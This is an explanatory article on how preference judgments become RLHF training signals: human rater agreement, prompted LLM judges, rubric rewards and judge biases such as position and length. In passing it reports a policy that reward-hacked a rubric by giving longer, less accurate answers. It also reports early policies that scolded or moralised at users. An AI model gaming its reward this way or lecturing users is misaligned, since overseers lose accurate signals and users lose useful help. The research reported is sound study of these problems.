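# Three sources of preference signals for training language models: prompted judges, Bradley-Terry reward models and direct preference models

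## From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own writing. A language model starts out predicting the next word of a text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, and for some of that training they need to tell good output from bad. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so for tasks like the letter, developers ask a person or another model to pick the better of two outputs. These choices are called preferences. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous in 2022, and developers of other leading models have used it extensively since.

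A user sends a prompt, and the model returns a response. One prompt can produce many different responses, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until the response ends. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses, called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps a situation to probabilities over actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, which receives a single reward.

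### Why raters compare

If developers ask raters for marks from one to five instead of comparisons, different raters use the scale very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments in both forms. The average mark ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Raters agreed somewhat more when they made comparisons. The correlation between one rater's ranking and the group's was between 0.777 and 0.923 with comparisons, and between 0.714 and 0.870 with marks. A harsh rater is harsh to both responses, so the harshness doesn't affect which one the rater prefers.

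*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) says the usual reason for asking people to compare is that they struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose. It traces this to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which claimed only that comparisons were easier for people "in some domains". Comparisons and ratings can also contradict each other. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher number, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes.

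A bare comparison doesn't record how much better one response is or whether both are bad. Some projects therefore also ask raters how strong their preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offered raters six grades, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", plus an option to reject both. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces such grades to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

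### The preference probability

Two raters who see the same pair may pick different winners, and one rater who sees it twice may switch. What a dataset of comparisons reveals is therefore a probability. For a prompt $x$ and responses $a$ and $b$, the preference probability $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. Dong and colleagues turn this into a "preference oracle", an imaginary device that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a verdict $y$:

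$$y \sim \mathrm{Ber}\big(P(a \succ b \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Ber}(p)$ stands for one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Response $a$ wins if $y = 1$, and response $b$ wins if $y = 0$. Every verdict in a dataset is one such toss. When the preference probability is 0.7, three verdicts in ten will on average go to $b$, even if nobody makes a mistake.

The definition is deliberately loose. It doesn't account for ties, specify who the rater is, or require the probabilities for different pairs to be consistent with one another. The Bradley-Terry model adds a consistency requirement by deriving each preference probability from the difference between two scores.

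### Why training needs a stand-in

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their published dataset holds 64,832 human comparisons. A single reinforcement learning run went through a million episodes, each with a new summary that needed a score, so one run required about fifteen times as many judgments as the dataset contains. Raters could not score the summaries in advance, because the policy changes with every update and the summaries do not exist until it generates them.

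OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, followed the same pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, after which the model was trained by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Money is the other constraint. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about 500,000 dollars, with much of the first batches thrown out.

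Developers therefore collect what comparisons they can afford, or none, and let something else supply the verdicts during training. There are three main candidates.

A prompted judge is a general language model that has not been trained on the comparisons at hand. It receives written instructions, the prompt, and one or two responses, and writes a score or a verdict.

A reward model takes the prompt and a single response and outputs one number. To compare two responses, you run the model on each and see which number is higher.

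A direct preference model receives the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that one response is preferred to the other. It learns from comparisons, as a reward model usually does, but it doesn't score each response separately.

### What training does with the signal

The simplest way to use the stand-in is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the stand-in scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues did this with up to 512 summaries per post.

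Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The long-standing algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the stand-in scores them. PPO makes a response more probable if it scored above expectation and less probable if it scored below. The expectation comes from an additional network, the value function, which learns alongside the policy to predict scores. PPO also limits how much any one update can gain by changing a response's probability, which is why it is called "proximal". It needs a lot of memory because, as Dong and colleagues point out, it keeps the policy, the value network, the reward model and a copy of the starting model loaded at once.

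Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt from the policy, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and usually divides the result by the group's spread. Training makes a response with a score of 3 less probable if the other responses average 5 and more probable if they average 1.

Both algorithms need a number for each response, but a stand-in that only compares responses does not directly give one. One solution is to use the outcome of a comparison as the reward. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, where they ran GRPO with a judge that compared each new response with one already in the dataset.

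In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the stand-in only labels one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss then trains the policy on those labels without a separate reward model. DPO is a training method, so despite the similar name it differs from a direct preference model, which is a source of verdicts that DPO can use as labels. Dong and colleagues ran DPO in rounds, each time sampling new responses from the current policy and labelling them with a trained stand-in.

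### The objective

A policy that chases the stand-in's score without limit will drift towards responses unlike any that the stand-in has met. Most RLHF methods therefore aim to maximise the score minus a charge for drifting:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

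$J(\pi)$ is the quantity to maximise, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, which stays fixed. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $x$ is a prompt from it, and $a$ is the policy's response to $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the variables in its subscript, $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the policy's distribution of responses to $x$, and $r(x,a)$ is the score of the response. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of divergence.

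Small changes in the penalty coefficient $\beta$ have a large effect on the policy's final divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting model against the same reward model, and the divergence was 3.8 with $\beta$ at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05. Best-of-$n$ selection has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.2 even for the best of 512. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

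### How often raters disagree

Published agreement rates for two-way comparisons mostly fall between 60% and 80%, while choosing at random would give 50%. The figures come from the two OpenAI projects above, OpenAI's earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety and, as a check, one overall judgment.

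| Source | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Authors with each other, best of four texts | about 60% (chance: 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired raters with each other, two summaries | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Hired raters with each other, varied requests | 72.6%; 77.3% in a separate group |
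| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers, dialogue | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall verdict | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, separate questions | 69.00% (helpfulness), 66.53% (safety) |

The difficulty of the pair matters as much as the rater. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, which compared two summaries from the same policy. Agreement reached about 95% on cases they had discussed. Training mostly produces hard pairs, since GRPO, for example, compares responses from the same policy.

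Some datasets report much higher agreement after filtering out annotations that disagree. The usual measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of ratings from NVIDIA, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers kept only the three most similar annotations of up to five. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they did the same filtering and also dropped every sample on which the remaining three annotations still differed widely, so the figure covers only the samples they kept. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for preferences derived from the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations, and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref.

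Disagreement among raters limits the accuracy of any predictor. Even with the exact preference probabilities, a predictor that always chose the likelier winner would match a single human verdict on a pair with probability $p$ only $\max(p, 1-p)$ of the time. Two independent raters from the same pool agree on that pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair had the same $p$, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters would imply $p \approx 0.84$ and an accuracy ceiling of 84%. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would equal the agreement rate, 72.6%. Any other distribution of $p$ with the same agreement rate gives a ceiling between these two.

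So a reward model that matches 75% of such verdicts might be close to the best possible score or nine points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. An accuracy of 95% on a test set suggests that its labels aren't single verdicts on ordinary pairs. They might be majority votes, for instance, which are less noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when the majority vote of three raters replaced a single rater's verdict.

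### Noise and real differences

A preference probability of 0.7 can mean that every rater wavers and picks $a$ seven times in ten, or that seven raters in ten firmly prefer $a$ and the other three firmly prefer $b$. With one verdict per pair, the two cases look identical in the data. Extra verdicts average out wavering, but when raters are divided they only measure the division more exactly. Majority verdicts from divided raters may also form a cycle across several responses, with $a$ preferred to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "noise" for unwanted variation that hides a true label, and counts disagreement that stems from people's own beliefs and experience as signal.

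Asking the same person twice separates the two, but few projects do it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated the task after three days. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample, but even on their own queries, these raters agreed with themselves about as often as strangers agree with each other in the table above. This suggests that raters' own inconsistency accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

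Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in marks. Of 683 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had rated near-identical exchanges, 136 had marks that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that some verdicts express no preference at all, because the rater had no opinion and had to answer anyway. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, they found that the less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. This is harder to reconcile with the coin-toss picture, because errors that lean one way do not cancel out as data accumulates.

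There is also good evidence of real differences between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. They read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or unclear prompts. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. However, nobody asked these raters again, so we can't tell whether a rater has a settled preference about length or wavers.

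The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues comes closer to measuring settled differences between people, because it averages over many choices by each person. They showed 15,000 people in five countries 20 prompts each, with four responses to choose from. In every country, people varied widely on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Some of that variation must be chance, because each person saw so few prompts. The researchers also selected the responses to differ in values, so the survey doesn't show how often people disagree about an ordinary pair of responses.

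*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic from random variation because only systematic variation has structure a model can learn. To learn how people differ, though, a model needs information about who made each judgment. Prompted judges, Bradley-Terry reward models and direct preference models don't receive this information in their basic forms, so they can't distinguish a 0.7 preference that arises because each person chooses a response 70% of the time from one that arises because 70% of people always choose it.

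## Prompting a language model to judge

A prompted judge is the quickest of the three sources to set up because it doesn't have to be trained on comparisons. Its preference probability replaces a human rater's, so the quality of the training signal depends on how closely the two match.

### From instruction to signal

The developer first writes the instruction and the criteria. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) phrases the task as a multiple-choice question. Its prompt contains a conversation, a principle for choosing between responses, and the two responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar layout, with a preamble explaining the task and, in some versions, a few worked examples.

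Longer prompts don't reliably improve a judge's agreement with people. Lee and colleagues measured how often the judge chose the same response as a human rater. Replacing a one-line preamble with detailed rating instructions raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but made almost no difference on helpful dialogue (67.8% and 67.6%). Worked examples raised agreement when the judge had to choose the less harmful response, but tended to lower it on the other two tasks. With detailed instructions and eight examples, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%.

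Next, software pastes in the user's prompt and one or two responses. If the conversation has several turns, the judge should see them all in one prompt. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) split the turns across separate prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the judge had trouble locating the earlier answer that a follow-up question referred to.

The software converts the judge's verdict into a label or a number, depending on the training method. Marks can also become labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had a judge mark two responses separately on four qualities, averaged each response's marks, and labelled the response with the higher average as chosen.

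### Comparisons, marks, reference answers and rubrics

The most direct question to ask a judge is which of two responses is better, usually with a tie allowed. The drawback is the number of pairs. A GRPO group of 16 responses needs 16 scores if the judge grades each response separately, but 120 verdicts if it compares every pair.

Having the judge score one response at a time avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may then miss small differences between responses. They add that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the developer changes the judge model. They had GPT-4 judge the same answers both ways. The two methods picked the same winner 97% of the time when neither produced a tie, but agreed only 70% of the time when ties were included.

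A reference answer helps a judge when the question has a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when GPT-4 solved it in a separate call, without seeing the other answers, and its solution was added to the grading prompt. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems that it misgraded, so the wrong answers in the prompt must have misled it.

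With a rubric, the judge answers a list of narrower questions, usually yes or no, and software adds up the results.

### Reading the verdict

One way to read a verdict is to let the judge write its answer and search the text for "A" or "B". The letter is a single sample from the judge's distribution over answers, so a judge that is almost undecided can produce the same letter as one that is certain.

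The other way is to read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two letters before it writes either. Other words take up some of the probability, so the software rescales the two numbers to sum to one:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{"A"})}{P(\text{"A"}) + P(\text{"B"})}$$

Here $P(\text{"A"})$ and $P(\text{"B"})$ are the probabilities of each letter coming next, and $p_A$ is the judge's preference probability for the response labelled A. Judges often favour a response because of where it stands in the prompt (position bias), so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair twice, swapped the responses the second time, and averaged. With invented numbers for two responses, $a$ and $b$:

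| Order | P("A") | P("B") | Probability that $a$ is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ is A, $b$ is B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| $b$ is A, $a$ is B | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.575 |

The letter "A" is more likely in both orders, so a judge that wrote down its most likely answer would choose $a$ the first time and $b$ the second. Zheng and colleagues call that a tie, whereas the average keeps the slight preference for $a$. A developer can use 0.575 as a "soft" label or round it up to 1, a "hard" label, as if the judge were certain. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels, which they attribute to their judge's calibration. When it gave an option 70%, that option was right roughly 70% of the time.

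Marks work the same way. If a judge puts 0.6 on the mark 4 and 0.4 on the mark 5, the expected mark is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4$, and a judge with 0.9 and 0.1 gives 4.1. Both judges would most likely write "4". Melikidze and colleagues tested this with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by another language model. Expected marks put the labelled winner strictly ahead in 76.7% of pairs and never tied, while written marks put it ahead in 75.4% and tied in 14.7%. If ties count as misses, as the definition implies, breaking them at random would raise the written marks to about 83%, so this result is weaker support for expected marks than it looks. The more useful comparison is with human verdicts, which expected marks matched 62.7% of the time and the most likely single mark 60.4%.

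Asking the judge to reason first makes its probabilities less informative, because the probability of one letter is usually close to 1 by the end of the reasoning. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by forcing every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. Melikidze and colleagues found that after reasoning, the judge put all its probability on one mark for every quality of both responses in 88% of pairs, and the labelled winner came out ahead less often (73.5%). Lee and colleagues found that reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, but they counted only which response the judge favoured, which would not show a loss of fine gradations. Reasoning may well improve the choice between two responses but still be a bad idea when the developer wants a finely graded number.

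### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They had a model write pairs of responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A second model, the "feedback model", judged each pair by one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, and they added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They fitted a reward model to the mixture and used it to train the policy.

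Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. Some of this advantage probably comes from better instructions rather than the change of labeller. The crowdworkers in this test had instructions to prefer responses that engaged with the question over evasive ones. The human labels came from an earlier project that had asked only which response was more harmful or harmless, and so had rewarded evasion.

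Zheng and colleagues measured how often a judge agrees with people on ordinary requests. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert on 85% of first-turn votes, and two experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

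GPT-4's 85% agreement with the experts does not show that it judged better than they did. Single verdicts are noisy, and since the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, the highest agreement any predictor could reach is between 81% and about 89%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched, as in most training pairs, to nearly 100% when one was far better.

Neither project compared human and AI labels directly as training data. Lee and colleagues did, at Google. They trained a small model (PaLM 2 XS) on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, once with a reward model fitted to human labels and once with a reward model fitted to labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then compared the results with each other and with the starting model:

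| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The policy trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue, which is not a detectable difference. The judge agreed with human raters on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% rate at which people agree with each other, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which makes the judge look better.

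Another variant skipped the reward model. The judge scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the expected score, rescaled to run from -1 to 1, was the reward. For summaries, PaLM 2 XS was the judge both with and without a reward model, so only the method of turning its judgments into rewards differed. People preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. The experiment didn't distinguish between two possible reasons. Fitting a reward model to the judge's labels may lose information. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses may also become "stale" as the policy changes, whereas a prompted judge isn't fitted to those responses.

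PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs. The policy trained on a reward model fitted to its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time. With the much better judge, the policy won 71% of the time, but the difference between the two win rates was not statistically significant. Errors in individual labels may partly cancel out over a large dataset. Lee and colleagues did find in another test that more accurate labels gave a better policy, but that test compared only two policies.

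### Agreement with people in recent judges

Newer judges come close to human agreement on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, the judge matched individual people on 86.7% of questions about whether a response broke a given rule, while people matched each other on 88.9%. The judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol, sorted factual answers into three categories and matched human labels 90% to 93% of the time. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database records describe the same thing. Cohen's kappa with the human consensus was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.81 for the older GPT-4o, compared with 0.90 between the two human annotators.

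Overall quality is harder to judge. The 62.7% that Melikidze and colleagues report for open-ended requests is near the bottom of the range for human raters. People also agree less on such questions. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one who agreed less with the rest. The other five reached only moderate agreement, but in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. When two people both picked an answer, they mostly picked the same one. A judge's agreement figure can therefore change a good deal depending on how researchers treat ties.

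The choice of human baseline also matters. Many studies compare the judge with the median of several raters, but compare the raters with each other. This favors the judge, because the median is less noisy than any one rater. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by leaving out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. The best judge from the original study fell below the left-out human overall on all three tasks they tested, which were rating code summaries, the notes programmers attach to code changes, and the readability of code. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. These are subjective ratings in one field, but they suggest that a more capable model doesn't necessarily agree more with people on matters of taste.

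A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend more on which people give the ratings than on which judge is used. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores with expert and crowdworker ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Noise doesn't explain the gap, because the crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did, and using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

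### Rubric rewards

Rubrics have become a common way to turn a judge's verdicts into a reward. Lambert describes them as an extension of the tools that first produced cheap preference labels, for tasks where no program can check the answer. Each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, and the weight is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

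$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k} |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the response and 0 if not. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of condolence, and the rubric has three criteria: the letter names the person who died (weight 5), offers a specific kind of help (weight 3), and tells the reader how to grieve (weight -2). A letter that names the person, offers no help and tells the reader how to grieve scores $(5 + 0 + 0)/10 = 0.5$. If it didn't tell the reader how to grieve, it would score $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$. An empty response scores 0.2, because it also doesn't tell the reader how to grieve. Every response to this prompt starts from the same 0.2, so the offset disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

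Negative criteria need careful instructions because a "yes" from the judge means the undesirable thing is present, which counts against the response. The grading prompt in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments explains this with examples. It also instructs the judge to pass a criterion with several parts only if the response meets all of them. The judge marks all the criteria in one call and writes a short explanation for each.

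Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts on about 3,200 yes-or-no labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for passes and fails so that the more common answer doesn't dominate. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, within the range other projects report for agreement between human experts. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

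### What has to be true for it to work

The judge must be able to tell good responses from bad ones on the task at hand, and some judges can't. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of the three frontier models, GPT-5 agreed on about 93% of criteria, but Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% in medicine, and almost all of its errors were passes that should have been fails. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs in which one response was objectively correct. GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer first, picked the correct response 56.6% of the time, when guessing would average 50%. Current models can solve far harder problems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4's mistakes in grading mathematics it could do show that a model that can solve a problem may still grade it badly, so developers need to test the judge on the grading itself.

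The written criteria must also capture what people want, and even a capable judge can't make up for something the criteria leave out. All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics were positive, and in a sample of the rubrics about 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something. After a policy was trained in medicine with a strong judge, the three frontier models using the rubric preferred its responses to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's responses on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without getting better.

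Part of the trouble is that people find it hard to put their standards into words. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) studied what AI agents should keep private and found that leading models disagreed substantially with each other when they had only instructions. They agreed more with each other, and with the researchers' own careful labels, when the prompt also showed how people had judged responses to the same request. These judgments seem to convey something that the instructions missed, but a developer who needs them for every prompt loses much of the convenience of a prompted judge.

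Finally, the verdicts must stay reliable on responses unlike those the developer checked. The evidence for a prompted judge's accuracy can become outdated, even though the judge itself doesn't become outdated in the way a reward model does. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with experts on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using different prompts and rubrics from those in training. The policy they trained was a much smaller model that kept changing. They acknowledge that the comparison tests the judges' general competence and not their accuracy during the training runs. Training makes the problem worse because it favours responses the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

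### Why developers use it anyway

A developer can use a prompted judge before anyone has collected comparisons, and can use it to assess responses that the policy has just generated. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The developer can also ask the judge to explain its verdicts and inspect the explanations, although a good explanation can persuade people as well as inform them. When Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the experts called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

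The strongest argument for prompting a judge is that people can read and change its criteria. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, whereas anyone can read 16 principles and object to one. Some of their policies scolded users or told them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to almost any provocative question. They rewrote the principles to discourage responses that overreacted or accused the user, and the behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions for raters and collect new labels. The judge needs no retraining after such a change, but the policy and any reward model fitted to the judge's old labels do.

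## Judge bias and its effect on training

A judge may give different verdicts when given the same prompt ten times. Averaging over enough calls removes this random error. A judge may also be biased, meaning that something irrelevant, such as which response comes first in the prompt, shifts its verdicts in the same direction on every call. Extra calls measure this bias more precisely but don't remove it.

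*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures random error with a flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one when the same comparison is repeated many times. Seven votes for A, two for B and one tie give a flip rate of 0.3. A judge that always picked the first response would be useless but have a flip rate of zero, so consistency on repeated calls is not evidence against bias.

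### Position

The standard test for position bias shows the judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. A judge that picks the same slot both times is inconsistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. With no ties allowed, the judges were inconsistent on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers responses that contain advertising, reports an average rate of 31.4% across eight judges and 24.4% for the most consistent judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the much older Llama3-8B.

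These rates mix bias with random error. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time, but its contradictions would favor the first and second slots equally. The direction of the contradictions is therefore more informative about bias than their number. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot on 1%, which can't be chance. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders on 11% of pairs and the second slot on 12%, which looks like random error.

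The direction also depends on the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues moved the article to the end, DeepSeek-V3.1 switched to favouring the second summary. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Judges also differ a good deal. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 908 pairs. It chose whichever response came second on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer on 142 pairs and showed only a mild position bias. A developer therefore has to test for the bias with the judge and prompt that will be used in training.

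*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports negligible position bias. Five judges compared pairs of identical responses and showed almost no preference for the first. But the judges could declare a tie, which is easy when the texts are identical, so the test is weak evidence about position bias between responses that differ but are close in quality.

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. If the first slot adds a fixed amount to a response's probability of winning, each response gets that amount once, so averaging cancels it. With a strongly biased judge, however, few usable preferences may remain. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict changed with the order on 53% of pairs, and averaging turned all of those into ties, which provide no preference signal for training.

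Zarei and colleagues tried to improve verdicts by letting judges answer "equal" and having them analyze each summary in writing before comparing. Together, these changes reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% when the judges assessed four criteria separately. However, the judges then named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons and mostly answered "equal". The "equal" option alone made overall verdicts less consistent in six of the eight combinations. Nobody checked whether these changes brought the judges closer to human preferences.

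A judge that scores one response at a time has no position bias, but every other bias remains. Swapping the order of two responses in a pairwise comparison does not remove those biases either. For example, a judge that prefers longer responses will still favor the longer one in both orders.

### Length and formatting

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for summary length, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. A longer summary can hold more facts, so some of that preference may be deserved. Padding a response without improving it gives a cleaner test. Soumik did this with 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Soumik also used a second set of pairs to compare the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. The bias score is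 the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | Preference for the padded response | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.68 |
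| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.10 |

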